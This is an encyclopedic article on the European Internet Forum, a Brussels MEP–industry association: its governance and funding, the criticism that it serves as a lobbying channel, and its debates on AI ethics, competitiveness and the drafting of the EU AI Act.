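# The European Internet Forum's debates on artificial intelligence and the EU AI Act

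## What the European Internet Forum is and how its debates work

The European Internet Forum (EIF) is a Brussels association in which Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) discuss digital policy with companies, trade bodies, non-profit groups and officials. MEPs host its debates, mostly inside the Parliament, and the Forum's company and association members pay for them. The debates have covered artificial intelligence since 2018, the year of the EU's AI strategy. The EU adopted the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2024. While the Parliament was working on the Act, the two MEPs who led that work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, hosted Forum debates on it.

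The main record of these events is the Forum's own reports. Its staff write them as summaries, mostly paraphrasing the speakers. The similarly named EU Internet Forum is a separate body that the European Commission runs to deal with illegal content online.

### Founding

Three MEPs from different political groups founded the association in March 2000: James Elles from the United Kingdom, Erika Mann from Germany and Elly Plooij-van Gorsel from the Netherlands. It is a non-profit under Belgian law and was called the European Internet Foundation until 2014. The European Internet Forum's *Political Leadership for Digital Society*, the web page that holds its statutes and bylaws, describes the founders' aim as a "neutral, transparent and non-partisan platform" for understanding how the internet would affect Europe's economy, society and governance.

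The European Internet Forum's *The story of EIF* gives the founders' own account. Plooij-van Gorsel recalls that a 1995 American exhibition in the Parliament about the "internet highway" was a wake-up call for her. She says the MEPs wanted an independent platform and that "it was not a lobbying organisation". Peter Linton, identified in the account as an adviser, remembers that the Parliament had a growing amount of digital legislation and no good way to reach the people who built the technology.

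Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, gives Linton a larger role. According to its *Lobbying under the radar* (2011), Linton, a senior consultant at the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, set up the Foundation. Both accounts can be true, since three MEPs could have founded the association while a consultant organised it. But they differ on who took the initiative, and much of the later argument about the Forum is about whose project it is.

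### Members and money

The Forum has political, business and associate members. Political members are sitting MEPs, who join free of charge and lose their membership when they leave Parliament. The Forum's *Members of European Parliament (MEPs)* listed 56 names in November 2026. Twenty-two belonged to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and 16 to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The others came from the liberal Renew Europe group, the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Greens and, in one case, the right-wing Patriots for Europe.

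Business members are companies with activities in at least three EU countries. Associate members are trade associations, non-governmental organisations, universities and similar bodies. The forum has over 100 business and associate members. Each must be on the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, and its representatives must have their own passes to enter the Parliament's buildings. Law firms and consultancies cannot normally join in their own right. A member may send one as its representative, but the firm must then take part under that member's name.

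The 2026 membership fee is €11,000 for companies, €2,200 for small and medium-sized companies and for associations with corporate members, and €550 for associations without corporate members. The statutes allow fees of up to €20,000 for companies and €4,000 for associates. These fees are the Forum's only income, so its mix of members determines where its funding comes from. Corporate Europe Observatory's *MEP-Industry fora* (2009) counted 37 business members paying €10,000 each and 46 associates paying between €500 and €2,000. It estimated a yearly budget "well above" €400,000, but its figures give a total between €393,000 and €462,000, with companies supplying at least four-fifths of the money.

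### Who decides

MEPs have a strong role in some of the Forum's bodies but do not sit on one of them. The Steering Committee sets the strategy and approves the programme of events. The European Internet Forum's *The driving forces behind our Forum* lists its members as ten MEPs, Elles as an outside member, and everyone on the Board. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian S&D member, chairs the committee. She followed Pilar del Castillo, a Spanish EPP member who held the post for 15 years. The committee tries to decide by consensus, and only the MEPs vote if consensus fails.

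MEPs may not sit on the Governing Board. Business and associate members nominate candidates and the whole membership elects them, but business members' nominees must hold a majority of the seats. The current chair, Audrey Scozzaro Ferrazzini, works for the chipmaker Qualcomm. Microsoft, Cisco, Vodafone, Orange, Telefónica and InterDigital also have seats, as do associate members such as Creative Commons and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms. The Board sets the fees, appoints the Director General who runs the staff, and makes the final decision on new members. Under the statutes, it also gives final approval to the programme of events after the Steering Committee has passed it. Every member has one vote in the yearly General Assembly, but MEPs cannot vote on the budget and accounts.

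Several of the political members work on the AI Act. Benifei, an Italian S&D member, sits on the Steering Committee. He was co-rapporteur for the Act, one of the two MEPs who steered it through Parliament, and now co-chairs Parliament's working group on its implementation. The other co-chair, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, belongs to the Forum but not to its Steering Committee. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, is vice-chair of the Steering Committee. He was a shadow rapporteur on the Act, negotiating for his political group, and before that he drafted the report of a special committee on artificial intelligence. Tudorache, the other co-rapporteur, left Parliament in 2024, and political members lose their place in the Forum when their mandate ends.

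The working group has no link to the Forum. It first met in October 2024. According to the European Parliament, at the group's February 2026 meeting members joined the people writing a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content to discuss their draft. Members then heard from Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, about the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the Act.

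### From suggestion to event report

Any member can suggest a debate. The Programming Committee, which is open to all members, turns the suggestions into a draft programme, and the Steering Committee decides the topic, format and time of year. The first MEP to volunteer hosts the debate, and the first business or associate member to volunteer coordinates it.

An organising committee forms around these two people. Any member can join it, propose speakers and comment on the plans in an online forum. Under the guidelines in the European Internet Forum's bylaws, the MEP makes the final decisions on the focus, speakers, agenda and date. The coordinator keeps the work on schedule and drafts a short introduction to the event, which the MEP approves. The committee should hold its first call at least four weeks before the event and have the programme ready at least two weeks before it. The Forum's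 secretariat sends the invitations.

At a debate, the MEP hosts and invited speakers present their views. Senior Commission officials have long taken part, so a debate may include both the officials who drafted a proposal and the MEPs who will amend it. The bylaws' guideline for a 90-minute debate is at most three guest speakers besides the host and the moderator, which leaves time for questions and comments from other participants.

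Some debates take place over a meal. In February 2020, for example, MEPs Patrick Breyer and Rasmus Andresen hosted a European Internet Forum lunch debate on encryption, data protection and law enforcement. The speakers included the president of EuroISPA, an association of internet service providers, and a policy manager from the Internet Society. The bylaws also allow for confidential exchanges by requiring outside guests to respect confidentiality where it applies. Confidential meetings in Brussels often follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

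The staff publish an event report afterwards. *Celebrating a quarter century of digital dialogue* (European Internet Forum, 2025) is a fair example, although it covers an anniversary reception rather than a debate. It opens with a one-paragraph summary and then takes the speakers in turn, mixing paraphrase with short quotations. It summarises the keynote by Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department for digital policy, in four sentences. They state that Viola wants Europe to invest in AI, quantum computing and chips, but include little of his reasoning.

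Besides debates, the Forum runs technology classes, filmed interviews with MEPs and study visits. In July 2016 the Forum and EU40, a network of younger MEPs, took 15 members of the Parliament on a four-day tour of Silicon Valley.

### The dispute over lobbying

The Parliament has official cross-party groups, called intergroups, which must declare outside financial support. The Forum is not an intergroup, and nor are similar associations that bring MEPs and businesses together around subjects such as energy, cars or banking. Corporate Europe Observatory calls these associations "MEP-industry forums". In 2011 it identified 15, including the Forum, and argued that they gave business privileged access to lawmakers without any of the rules that bind intergroups. In the Observatory's press release about the research, *Under the radar lobbying must be tackled* (2011), campaigner Olivier Hoedeman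 said that lobbyists had set up many of the forums "with the clear intention of influencing the work of the Parliament".

Four years later, Corporate Europe Observatory found that little had changed. A table in its *Lobbying under the radar continues* (2015) lists Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Vodafone, Nokia and Disney among the Forum's corporate backers. It also shows that the Forum was on the Transparency Register. The Observatory rated the Forum's disclosure of members and finances as "moderate", the best mark any forum in the table received. Several others published neither their members nor their finances.

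The Observatory has less evidence about the Forum than about some of the other groups. Its 2011 article describes MEPs proposing texts that closely matched industry demands, but these cases involve the forums for cars and financial services and the Transatlantic Policy Network, which links European and American politicians with business. The longer case studies from 2015 cover energy, transport, finance and trade. The Observatory's criticism of the Forum rests on the membership list, the size of the fees, Linton's role and a general charge of "undue influence" by large technology companies. These are reasons to look closely at who gets access, but they do not show that a Forum debate changed a law.

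Not all MEPs object to the forums being used for lobbying. Mario David, then a vice-president of the European People's Party, told the Observatory in 2009 that the forums did serve for lobbying, and that this was "much more transparent" than the usual kind.

The Forum's main reply to the complaint is that MEPs lead it. This describes a single debate well, because the MEP hosting it makes the final decisions on the speakers and agenda. It is less accurate for the association as a whole, where a Board without MEPs controls the budget, hires the Director General and gives the programme its final approval. The 13 Board members also outnumber the ten MEPs on the Steering Committee, though they cannot outvote them. But the complaint was mostly about access, and a company can benefit, even without a vote, from spending an hour and a half in a room with the MEP who is amending a law or from helping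 that MEP put the panel together.

Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, objects to sitting MEPs leading such organisations at all. Schmoland (2025), in *MEP-led lobby organisations*, criticises registered lobby groups that have MEPs on their executive or governing boards, and wants Parliament to ban its members from these roles or at least require them to declare them. Her examples are the Kangaroo Group, a business forum dating from 1979, and SME Europe, which shares a logo with the EPP group. She does not discuss the European Internet Forum, whose statutes keep MEPs off its Board. However, an MEP chairs the Forum's Steering Committee and acts as its public spokesperson, so it is still fairly close to her definition.

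In the same week, the news outlet Contexte published an article on the Parliament's forums. According to Ground News's summary (2025), members describe the forums as merely places of exchange, while campaign groups object to their governance and see them as a channel for lobbying out of public view. The summary lists an "Internet" forum with those for food and energy, but has no findings about it.

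The European Internet Forum states that annual fees are its only funding and that it accepts no sponsorship for particular activities. This rules out a single company sponsoring a debate, a practice that the Observatory documented at the European Energy Forum. BP hosted a dinner debate there in April 2015 and used it to promote gas to an audience that included MEPs and Commission officials. But companies have supplied most of the European Internet Forum's fees, and its policy is unclear about help in kind. In the Forum's *Business membership candidates*, a set of statements for the 2024 Board election, the candidate from Cisco mentions his company's support for MEP delegations to Israel and to the Mobile World Congress trade fair. The candidate from the software firm ServiceNow gives a similar list that also includes events on AI. Neither explains what the support was, and it may have meant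 speakers or staff time.

Five MEPs, including Benifei, went to the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona with the European Internet Forum in 2026. The Forum thanked GSMA, the mobile operators' association that organises the fair, for its "collaboration and hospitality". The Forum does not pay for MEPs' travel or hotels unless its Board approves an exception. It may pay for meals, shared transport and entrance tickets, and it must tell MEPs when the value exceeds €150, above which they have to disclose it. Hospitality from an industry body may be as modest as a ticket, but it is still a benefit, and a ban on sponsorship does not clearly cover it.

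The Forum also replies that it takes no policy positions. It therefore has none of its own to promote to MEPs, but its members do, and the choice of topics and speakers can favour one side of a debate. In 2024, Qualcomm's candidate called the Forum "by far the most influential voice" in Brussels debates on digital policy, and Microsoft's thought it could have "an even greater impact on the Brussels policy agenda". Both wanted their colleagues' votes, so their statements are weak evidence that the Forum has influence, but better evidence of why companies pay €11,000 a year to belong to it.

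That sum is small compared with the digital industry's total spending on EU lobbying. A study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the total at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (2025). The AI Act was one of the main targets.

### The AI Act in outline

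The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, which checks that they meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. The next level requires openness, so people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry minimal risk and no new duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where the member states'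 governments sit, had worked out its position by December 2022, and the Parliament had done so by June 2023. They agreed on a single text in December 2023 in trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. Both institutions approved the text in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. Its duties were due to apply in stages, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

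## Ethics and competitiveness: the debates before the AI Act was proposed

The Forum discussed AI before the EU had a strategy for it, though the subject was robots. On 30 November 2016 Emilian Pavel, a Romanian S&D member, opened a debate on how people and robots should work together, and Michał Boni, a Polish EPP member, closed it. Parliament was drafting a request for the Commission to propose civil law rules on robots, and adopted the request in February 2017. The speakers were Georg von Wichert, who led a robotics research group at Siemens, Greg Corrado, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, Simon Hegelich, a professor of political data science at the Technical University of Munich, and Khalil Rouhana, a director in the Commission's digital department.

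No event report on this debate has come to light, and the exchange with the audience took place under the Chatham House rule. This account therefore relies on the introduction that the European Internet Forum (2016) published with the programme. The introduction lists the benefits of robots at length, from cheaper production and safer traffic to better prediction of crime, and covers ethics and fundamental rights more briefly. It advises considering threats, "but first of all - advantages", and urges the Commission and governments to promote research and jobs through better robots. This is close to a policy position, and the Forum does not take policy positions, although the wording may have been the organisers' own. The AI Act later restricted one of the listed benefits, crime prediction, by banning systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based on profiling alone.

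### The Commission's 2018 strategy

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. According to Niklas and Dencik's *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Commission aimed to strengthen research and get more businesses to use AI, to prepare workers and welfare systems for changes in the labour market, and to provide an ethical and legal framework. The plans for that framework included ethics guidelines and changes to the rules on liability for faulty products.

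Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, explained the plan in The European Files' *Artificial Intelligence, a digital, industrial and societal revolution* (2018), a magazine issue about the strategy. The target was €20 billion in public and private investment over the three years to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the following decade. The Commission had appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group to write the ethics guidelines and recommend policy. Anyone else could contribute through the European AI Alliance, an online platform. Gabriel hoped that other countries would use the EU's guidelines as a reference, as they had its data protection rules.

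### The June 2018 debate on ethics

Pavel hosted a lunchtime debate, "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", on 19 June 2018, eight weeks after the strategy came out. The speakers, an engineer from Nokia, a robotics professor and a Commission official, were asked what Europe should do first to help ensure that AI respects human rights worldwide. The event report by the European Internet Forum (2018) lists no speaker from a consumer or civil rights group.

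Pavel spoke first and called for more legislation than the other speakers did. He expected AI to spread into every part of life and thought this required agreement on values, ideally leading to global standards. He said the EU should lead with legislation and codes of conduct that fully respected its Charter of Fundamental Rights. He did not list the uses of AI that this legislation should cover, at least in the summary.

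Leo Kärkkäinen, who led Nokia's work on AI, said that programmers used to write the rules a program followed, but now define a problem and let the system derive its behaviour from data. He suggested that ethics could be added afterwards as a set of rules on top of the learned behaviour, and that adding them could also expose biases in the data or the code. Suppose a company trains a system on its past hiring decisions, then adds a rule that men and women with equal qualifications must get equal scores. If the rule keeps overriding the system's scores, the past decisions may have been biased. But such rules catch only the problems that somebody anticipated, and the underlying system still has whatever it learned from the data.

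Kärkkäinen also discussed competition, calling access to data the main barrier to entry. He thought Europe was behind China, with its huge population, and the United States, whose companies sell products that generate data, and he proposed open data sets as a remedy. Marie-Noëlle Semeria, chief technology officer of the energy company Total, was more hopeful in The European Files that September. She accepted that the United States and China led in personal data and online shopping, but thought Europe had a huge asset in its industrial data. If she was right, Europe's problem was getting companies to share data more than a shortage of it, and open public data sets would be only a partial solution.

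Raja Chatila, a professor who chaired an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering association IEEE, made the most detailed requests. He argued that AI had to be "trustworthy" or nobody would want it. He said the humans behind the machines must be "responsible and liable for what the machines do", so companies would have to disclose how their systems worked and make them auditable, so that the reasons for a decision were clear. He also wanted agreement on which decisions people should never delegate to a machine. This was probably the hardest of his requests, and the event report does not record how he would have chosen those decisions. He called for research on building ethics into the design, standards for industry, independent authorities to certify compliance, and training at universities and at work.

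Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for digital industry, presented the strategy. She described "digital innovation hubs" that would help companies adopt AI at an affordable cost and find the data they needed. She argued that the EU also needed common ethical principles, because differing national ones could create barriers within the single market.

According to the event report, the Commission was asking for €9.3 billion in the EU's next long-term budget, "notably to support the uptake of AI at all industrial levels". Gabriel, however, put the Commission's proposal for the whole Digital Europe programme for 2021 to 2027 at €9.2 billion, of which €2.5 billion was for AI. The rest was €4.7 billion for supercomputing and cybersecurity, €1.3 billion for helping organisations use digital technology, and €700 million for advanced digital skills. The €0.1 billion difference is minor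 and may be a slip by Sioli or the note-taker, but the event report also gives the impression that the Commission wanted nearly four times as much for AI as the programme set aside for it. Some money for AI was also due to come from Horizon Europe, the research programme, under a separate budget line of at least €16 billion for "Digital and Industry".

### The race with China and the United States

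Eight months later, the Forum turned to competitiveness. On 19 February 2019 Pilar del Castillo, its chair at the time, hosted a debate on how Europe could succeed against China and the US "in the global race for AI leadership". The Forum's video list describes the debate in one sentence and names no other speakers, and no event report has come to light. The best guide to del Castillo's thinking is her article in The European Files, published five months before the debate, which she signed as an MEP and as chair of the Forum.

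The article is mostly about investment. Private investors put between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission had raised its spending on AI research by 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, but del Castillo did not think public money could close the gap. She saw EU research funds as the "glue" between the efforts of governments and companies. She welcomed the Digital Europe programme because it would give smaller companies places to test AI and would create libraries of algorithms that anyone could use.

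She also wanted research on the social, ethical and liability questions, and said the EU should start at once on ethics guidelines, as well as on retraining workers and keeping talented people in Europe. But she did not ask for a law on AI itself. The legislation she praised was about sharing data and building networks.

The ethical and competitive framings of AI overlap more than the titles of the debates suggest. Chatila defended trustworthy AI partly by arguing that it would sell, and Sioli wanted common principles partly to protect the single market. Niklas and Dencik found both concerns in European policy papers from decades earlier, when officials feared competition from the United States and Japan and already worried about jobs and rights. They also point out that the EU's early data protection law owed much to the wish to build a common market.

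The two framings define success differently. For Pavel and Chatila, it meant AI that respects people's rights and has someone who answers for its mistakes, and Europe could achieve this while spending less than its rivals. If AI is a race, only relative position counts, so any rule that slows European companies looks like a handicap. The framings also conflict over data, because a company that wants to catch up needs more of it, while a person whose records are in the data set may want limits on its use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had begun to apply less than four weeks before the June 2018 debate, yet the event report records no discussion of how Kärkkäinen's open data sets would fit with it.

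Rules were also probably not what held Europe back. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) agreed with del Castillo that Europe was performing far below its potential, but mainly blamed a fragmented digital market, trouble attracting skilled people and foreign investment, and weak commercial competitiveness. A single set of EU rules might even reduce that fragmentation, as Sioli argued. The race framing has lasted nonetheless. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began CSIS's interview *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) by asking Sioli whether Europe was really falling behind and whether it was "only about regulation".

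### The White Paper of 2020

The Commission tried to serve both aims in its White Paper of 19 February 2020, a consultation document that set out "a European approach to excellence and trust". It used "excellence" to cover research, investment and wider use of AI, and "trust" to cover the rules. Martin Ulbrich, a Commission official whose remarks appear in Digital Watch's *Fighting Covid-19 with AI*, called this a twin objective. He thought the two were hard to balance, especially in an emergency like the pandemic, when regulation could delay a useful response.

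The White Paper called for new requirements on high-risk AI, so the definition of high risk mattered a great deal. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for technology companies, wanted the definition to reflect a system's complexity and the likelihood and irreversibility of the worst harm, as the journalist Samuel Stolton reported when the consultation closed in June. More than 1,250 organisations and individuals responded, according to EU Reporter. The results were on the agenda of the AI Alliance's assembly that October, by which time the Alliance had over 4,000 members. The European Commission devoted one plenary session to excellence and another to trust.

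There is no known report of a Forum debate on the White Paper. The Forum held a lunch on encryption the day before the document came out, then moved its events online because of the pandemic. The European Internet Forum (2020) counted over 40 virtual debates in roughly two years, so it may have held one on the White Paper for which no report is known. The available event reports from those months cover other subjects, such as the blocking of online shoppers from other countries. The Forum also filmed an interview with the Greek MEP Eva Kaili on AI and its regulation.

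In one of those debates, on cybersecurity in December 2020, Claire Vishik of the chipmaker Intel warned that agencies were separately certifying parts of the same complex systems, using different methods and measures, and that the spread of "intelligent systems" was making this worse. She wanted the schemes to recognise one another's results. Her warning suggests that the independent certification Chatila wanted would be of limited use until there is agreement on what to measure.

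### Chatila's requests and the 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Brussels think tank CEPS invited Sioli to explain it. The proposal clearly reflects several of Chatila's requests from 2018. Providers of high-risk systems would have to keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging, which would give auditors records to examine. Providers could show that they met the requirements by following European standards, and Chatila had also wanted standards for industry.

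The proposal did less to meet his other requests. He wanted independent authorities to certify compliance, but it let most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Outside bodies had a role mainly in biometric identification and in products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check. On the reasons for decisions, the proposal required systems to be clear enough for the organisation using them to interpret the results, but it gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act gives them that right for some high-risk systems.

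The proposal also did not list decisions that only humans may take. Apart from its bans and its general duty of human oversight, the closest it came to Chatila's idea was a rule that two people had to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acted on it. The proposal set duties and fines but did not settle who would be liable to compensate people harmed by an AI system. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

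The resemblance between Chatila's remarks and the proposal has simpler explanations than the Forum's influence, although Sioli heard him speak in 2018 and presented the proposal three years later. EU product safety law had used standards and conformity assessments for decades. The Commission's strategy had promised ethics guidelines and a review of liability before the debate took place. Chatila and Kärkkäinen also both sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines of April 2019 took "trustworthy" AI as their theme and included auditability. If Chatila's views did reach the people drafting the proposal, they more likely did so through months of work in that group than through one lunch. Showing that the lunch had an influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed soon afterwards or an official's note that mentioned it.

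## Debates on the proposed AI Act in 2021 and 2022

The April 2021 proposal put most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, so a company first had to work out whether its system was high-risk. The Forum is not known to have debated the proposal in 2021. It held two debates on it in 2022, and speakers at both asked for a clearer text.

### How the proposal defined a high-risk system

Under the proposal, an AI system could be high-risk because of the product it belonged to. To qualify this way, the system had to be a product covered by one of the listed EU safety laws, on goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. A safety component was a part that protected people or whose failure would endanger them, such as software that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open. The product law also had to require an outside body to check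 the product before sale.

The proposal also classed a system as high-risk if it was used for listed purposes in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice. Ranking software, for example, would face many new duties if it was used to sort job applicants, but none if it was used to sort holiday photos.

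The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, had to manage the system's risks for as long as it was in use, train and test it on suitable data, and write technical documentation. The provider also had to build in automatic logs and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The conformity assessment came next, and after the sale the provider had to keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

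The adopted Act kept both tests but loosened them. A system with a listed use is no longer classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, though the provider must document that judgement and register the system. For products, the Digital Omnibus of 2026 narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition did not give providers "the necessary clarity".

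### January 2022: definitions, bans and small firms

Benifei hosted the first debate on 25 January 2022. According to the event report by EIF (2022), he said that MEPs wanted clearer definitions to give the text more legal certainty. He added that the Act would have to fit with the EU's data protection law and with two laws on online platforms then under negotiation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The report does not specify which definitions he meant, but the definition of AI was an obvious candidate. The proposal covered software that used any of several listed techniques, including statistical methods, so a sales forecast in a spreadsheet might have counted as AI. The final Act instead defines AI as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

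Yordanka Ivanova, a legal officer in the Commission's AI policy unit, defended the risk-based approach as proportionate because it regulated only where strictly necessary. She wanted the rules to stay flexible because the technology was developing fast, and she promised support for small firms. Gross (2021), the head of her unit, had made the same case to Parliament four months earlier in *Artificial intelligence, the EU data strategy and the Digital Compass*, summing up the requirements as "light but effective". Julien Vignon, AI policy lead at the French economy ministry, also backed the approach. France had taken over the Council presidency that month and was leading the member states' work on the text. He said France was proposing changes to make the rules clearer and easier to enforce without undue burdens on providers.

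Andrea Renda, a researcher at CEPS, called the proposal a good first step but incomplete. He said a risk-based law could be very conservative and hold back innovation, or could adapt over time and make clear to developers how much to worry about each application. He thought the process for applying and updating the law mattered most, because a very prescriptive text would be "obsolete by the time it hits the market". He therefore wanted a governance system with enough resources and coordination.

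Later events partly support Renda. ChatGPT came out that November, and the final Act needed rules for general-purpose models that the proposal lacked. The Act does let the Commission add high-risk uses within the eight areas unless Parliament or the Council objects, but the Commission cannot add banned practices this way. When apps that make fake nude images of real people became widespread, the EU had to pass an amending law, and the ban began to apply only on 2 December 2026. Elected lawmakers arguably should decide what to ban, but requiring legislation makes the list slow to change.

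Frederico Oliveira Da Silva spoke for BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. He accepted the risk-based approach but said that the proposal did too little for consumers and that they should have rights to transparency and redress. He also asked for clearer and more ambitious bans. The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities and allowed emotion recognition as long as people knew about it, although the event report gives both as examples of practices already banned. The final Act extends the social scoring ban to companies and prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It lets people complain to the authorities but gives them no right to compensation.

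Emilia Tantar chaired the AI focus group of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. She welcomed the proposal as the "solid ground" that small firms needed, and her group sought changes on five points:

- clearer definitions
- conformity assessment and the cost of compliance
- standards
- liability along the whole value chain
- access to testing environments

Liability along the chain matters to small firms because they often build on components from larger companies and cannot see inside them. The final Act requires suppliers to give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs, and the Omnibus added fines for those that do not. This helps small firms comply but does not settle who is liable. On costs, the Act allows small firms simpler documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them. The worst outcome has been on standards, which were not ready when the duties were due to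 start. Without them, a small firm has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy.

### Two interviews and a Microsoft event

The Forum also filmed interviews with Kaili, on AI and its regulation, and with Tudorache, on the AI Act and transatlantic cooperation. The Forum's short descriptions of the interviews give only these subjects, and no transcripts have been found. At an event run by Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, Kaili said that the Act was meant to provide legal certainty across the 27 member states and keep the EU in the lead in setting global rules for the internet. It is unknown whether she told the Forum the same.

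The Forum's calendar also listed the "Data Science & Law Forum 4.0", a Microsoft event whose programme covered public trust in AI and large language models. The calendar entry is marked "Posted by Microsoft", and Microsoft's *Creating a common approach to Responsible AI development in Europe* describes the 2021 edition as the company's third. In his foreword to the company's report on that edition, *Data Science & Law Forum 3.0 Summary Report*, Casper Klynge (2021) praised the Commission's vision for AI regulation as "important and ambitious". He had met the European Internet Forum's members in 2018, when he was Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry.

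### December 2022: who would supervise AI

Tudorache, then a member of the Forum's Steering Committee, hosted a debate on AI governance on 7 December. The event report gives no year, but it must have been 2022. The Forum's announcement mentions the more than 3,500 amendments that MEPs tabled in mid-2022, and on 7 December 2023 Tudorache was in the final trilogue.

The debate on governance concerned who would supervise companies and keep the rules consistent. The original proposal left most supervision to national authorities in the 27 member states, which might interpret the same rule differently. According to EIF's event report, Tudorache said the text now included a European layer of responsibility for both monitoring and enforcement, which the original proposal had lacked. He also wanted companies and other interested groups to have a structural role in decisions.

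Kilian Gross, head of the Commission's AI policy unit, said the basic structure had survived the amendments. He stressed the role of the European AI Board, a body of national representatives. It would help authorities resolve conflicts, advise on the Commission's detailed rules under the Act, work on guidance for companies, and have powers over cross-border investigations. The event report attributes these powers to the Commission's proposal, but in the 2021 text the Board mostly advised and assisted the Commission. Gross may have been describing the stronger Board in the position the Council had agreed the day before. Miguel Valle del Olmo, from the Spanish economy ministry, also supported the Board and thought it would harmonise administrative practice.

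In the final Act, the Board coordinates and advises but cannot impose fines. National authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. A separate advisory forum gives industry, civil society and academics the formal role that Tudorache wanted. The Omnibus then strengthened supervision at EU level. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines.

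Everyone who discussed regulatory sandboxes supported them, though not always for the same companies. Gross described a protected area where small companies could develop systems under supervision. Nichole Francis Reynolds, head of global government relations at ServiceNow, a large company, wanted room for "industries like ours" to test systems and find out which practices work. Valle del Olmo said that the draft Act had inspired Spain's sandbox, which would include a monitoring phase to detect incidents and risks in high-risk systems.

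The proposal had made sandboxes optional, but the final Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. Large companies may take part, but small ones get priority. A company agrees a plan with the authority, and if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines for breaking the Act during the test. It is still liable for any damage. The Omnibus moved the deadline for setting up the sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027 and allowed the AI Office to run one for the systems it supervises.

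Tudorache and Francis Reynolds also wanted the EU and the United States to stay close. Francis Reynolds praised the work of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, and said that common rules would make compliance easier for companies and benefit consumers. Tudorache wanted standards to be "relevant globally". If American customers expect different standards, a company that follows European ones to comply with the Act may have to test the same system again. The final Act's definition of AI closely follows that of the OECD, whose members include the United States, but the tests may still differ.

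### A diagnostic device under two laws

Koen Cobbaert, a senior manager for standards and regulation at the medical equipment maker Philips, said that the AI Act had to be clear in itself and about how it fitted with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. He said the device rules were already causing supply problems, and more legal uncertainty could harm patients and discourage investment. He acknowledged that the Council had improved the text, but still saw a big gap between policymakers, computer scientists and safety engineers.

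Take software that examines lung scans and marks spots that may be cancer. The device rules treat it as a medical device, and because doctors will use its results for diagnosis, it falls into class IIa or higher. Devices in these classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has appointed to check products. The software is therefore a product under a listed law that requires an outside check, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act as well. Its maker then has two sets of duties:

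| Subject | Medical device rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Evidence | Clinical evaluation of safety and performance | Suitable data, and tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Documentation | Design, manufacture and testing | Also training data, logging and human oversight |
| Quality management | Required | Required, including procedures for handling data |
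| After the sale | Surveillance and reports of serious incidents | Monitoring, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

Suppose the software misses more tumours in women because its training data included few scans of women. Under the device rules, the clinical evaluation should reveal the problem, and the maker must treat it as a risk to patients. Under the AI Act, the maker must also look for the bias in the training data. Checking both the data and the results makes sense, but the maker could do much of the same analysis twice, for assessors who may expect different things.

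The adopted Act removes some of the duplication. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its existing device assessment, and the maker can keep one set of technical documentation and build the AI duties into its existing risk and quality management systems. But the maker still has to satisfy two laws, and the notified body needs expertise in AI.

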